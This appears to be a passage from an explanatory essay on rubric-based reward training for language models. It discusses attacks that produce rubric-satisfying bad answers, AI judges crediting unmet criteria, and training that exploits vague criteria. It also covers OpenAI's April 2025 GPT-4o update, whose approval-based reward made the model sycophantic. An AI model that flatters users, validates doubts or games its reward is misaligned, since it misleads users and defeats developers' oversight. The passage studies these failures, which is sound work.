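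The attacking model has to write a deliberately bad answer that still meets the rubric. When it only described possible flaws, accuracy was 71.7%. When it wrote an answer that met the rubric but didn't try to make it bad, accuracy was 72.8%. Three language models trained on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. That is encouraging, but GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons, and a smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, had checked the criteria elsewhere in the study. The attack can also find only flaws that one AI model can produce and another can recognise.

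*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises the rubric during training. Fan and Yoon first showed that judges often credit answers that don't meet a criterion. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the parts that met it, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks instead, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases.

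Under this method, the judge scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, then counts only the lowest score. After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model fails most often and rewrites vague wording. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a revision only if the new wording agrees better with reference judgments on held-out cases and keeps the original meaning. Without these checks, the rubric might drift towards whatever the model already does.

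Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with an answer key, was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with ordinary rubric training. Padding an answer doesn't make it match the key, so this is better evidence than another AI judge's preference. Gains on a difficult set of HealthBench cases were smaller, at 2.5 to 3.2 points. Fan and Yoon changed the scoring rule, the weights and the wording, and added a separate reward for facts that a small model could recover from the answer. The overall gains therefore don't show how much each change contributed.

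Both methods fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to revise the reward instead of fixing it in advance. But the pair's theoretical guarantee depends on a person who can see what has got worse, and these systems mostly leave that judgment to other AI models.

### An added signal that made things worse

An added measure appears to have done harm in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model's responses were aimed at pleasing users, not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

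OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded sycophancy.

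An invented example shows how this can happen in a weighted sum. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 3 points higher on users' approval. If approval has 20% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, flattery changes the reward by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, and training discourages it. If approval has 30%, the change is +0.2, and training encourages flattery even though it still scores lower on the main signal.

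Budde's guarantee that adding a measure can't lower congruity applies only when designers know the best weights. The approval signal did contain information, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, and the signal had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The checks before release also missed the problem. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. A small trial with users also went well, but its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it had the same weakness as the new signal. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. It later said this was the wrong decision, promised to test for sycophancy before release, and said it would block a launch over such concerns even when the measurements looked good.

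OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the approval signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy.

### Where the comparison with people fails

The common-measures bias matters much less for rubrics than for scorecards. Criteria written for a single prompt are unique to it, but the judge model gives a verdict on each one and a formula applies the stated weights. The judge may still credit a criterion wrongly, as the deletion test showed, like a supervisor who ticks every box without checking.

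Training also searches for omissions much more thoroughly than an employee does. A manager may try a few ways of raising his score in a year, and fear of being caught or pride in his work may stop him. In the September study, each run scored 153,600 answers (300 steps, 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt). Any habit that raised the reward became more common, whether or not anyone had thought of it. A vague criterion such as "well-organised" appears in many rubrics, so a trick that satisfies it raises the reward on many prompts. When the researchers retrained the model and tracked it, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

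Employees often keep doing unmeasured work reasonably well out of habit or professional standards. A language model also starts with useful habits from its earlier training, but rubric training doesn't reward it for keeping habits that the rubric omits. Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in the September study, a penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness also stopped the model from learning much from the rubric.

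Developers have an advantage over firms because they can save copies of the model throughout training and go back to the best one. A firm can't return its staff to the habits they had before a bad bonus scheme. But to pick the best copy, developers need some measure outside the reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the cheap judge, the training reward was still at or near its highest at the end, long after the panel's scores had peaked.
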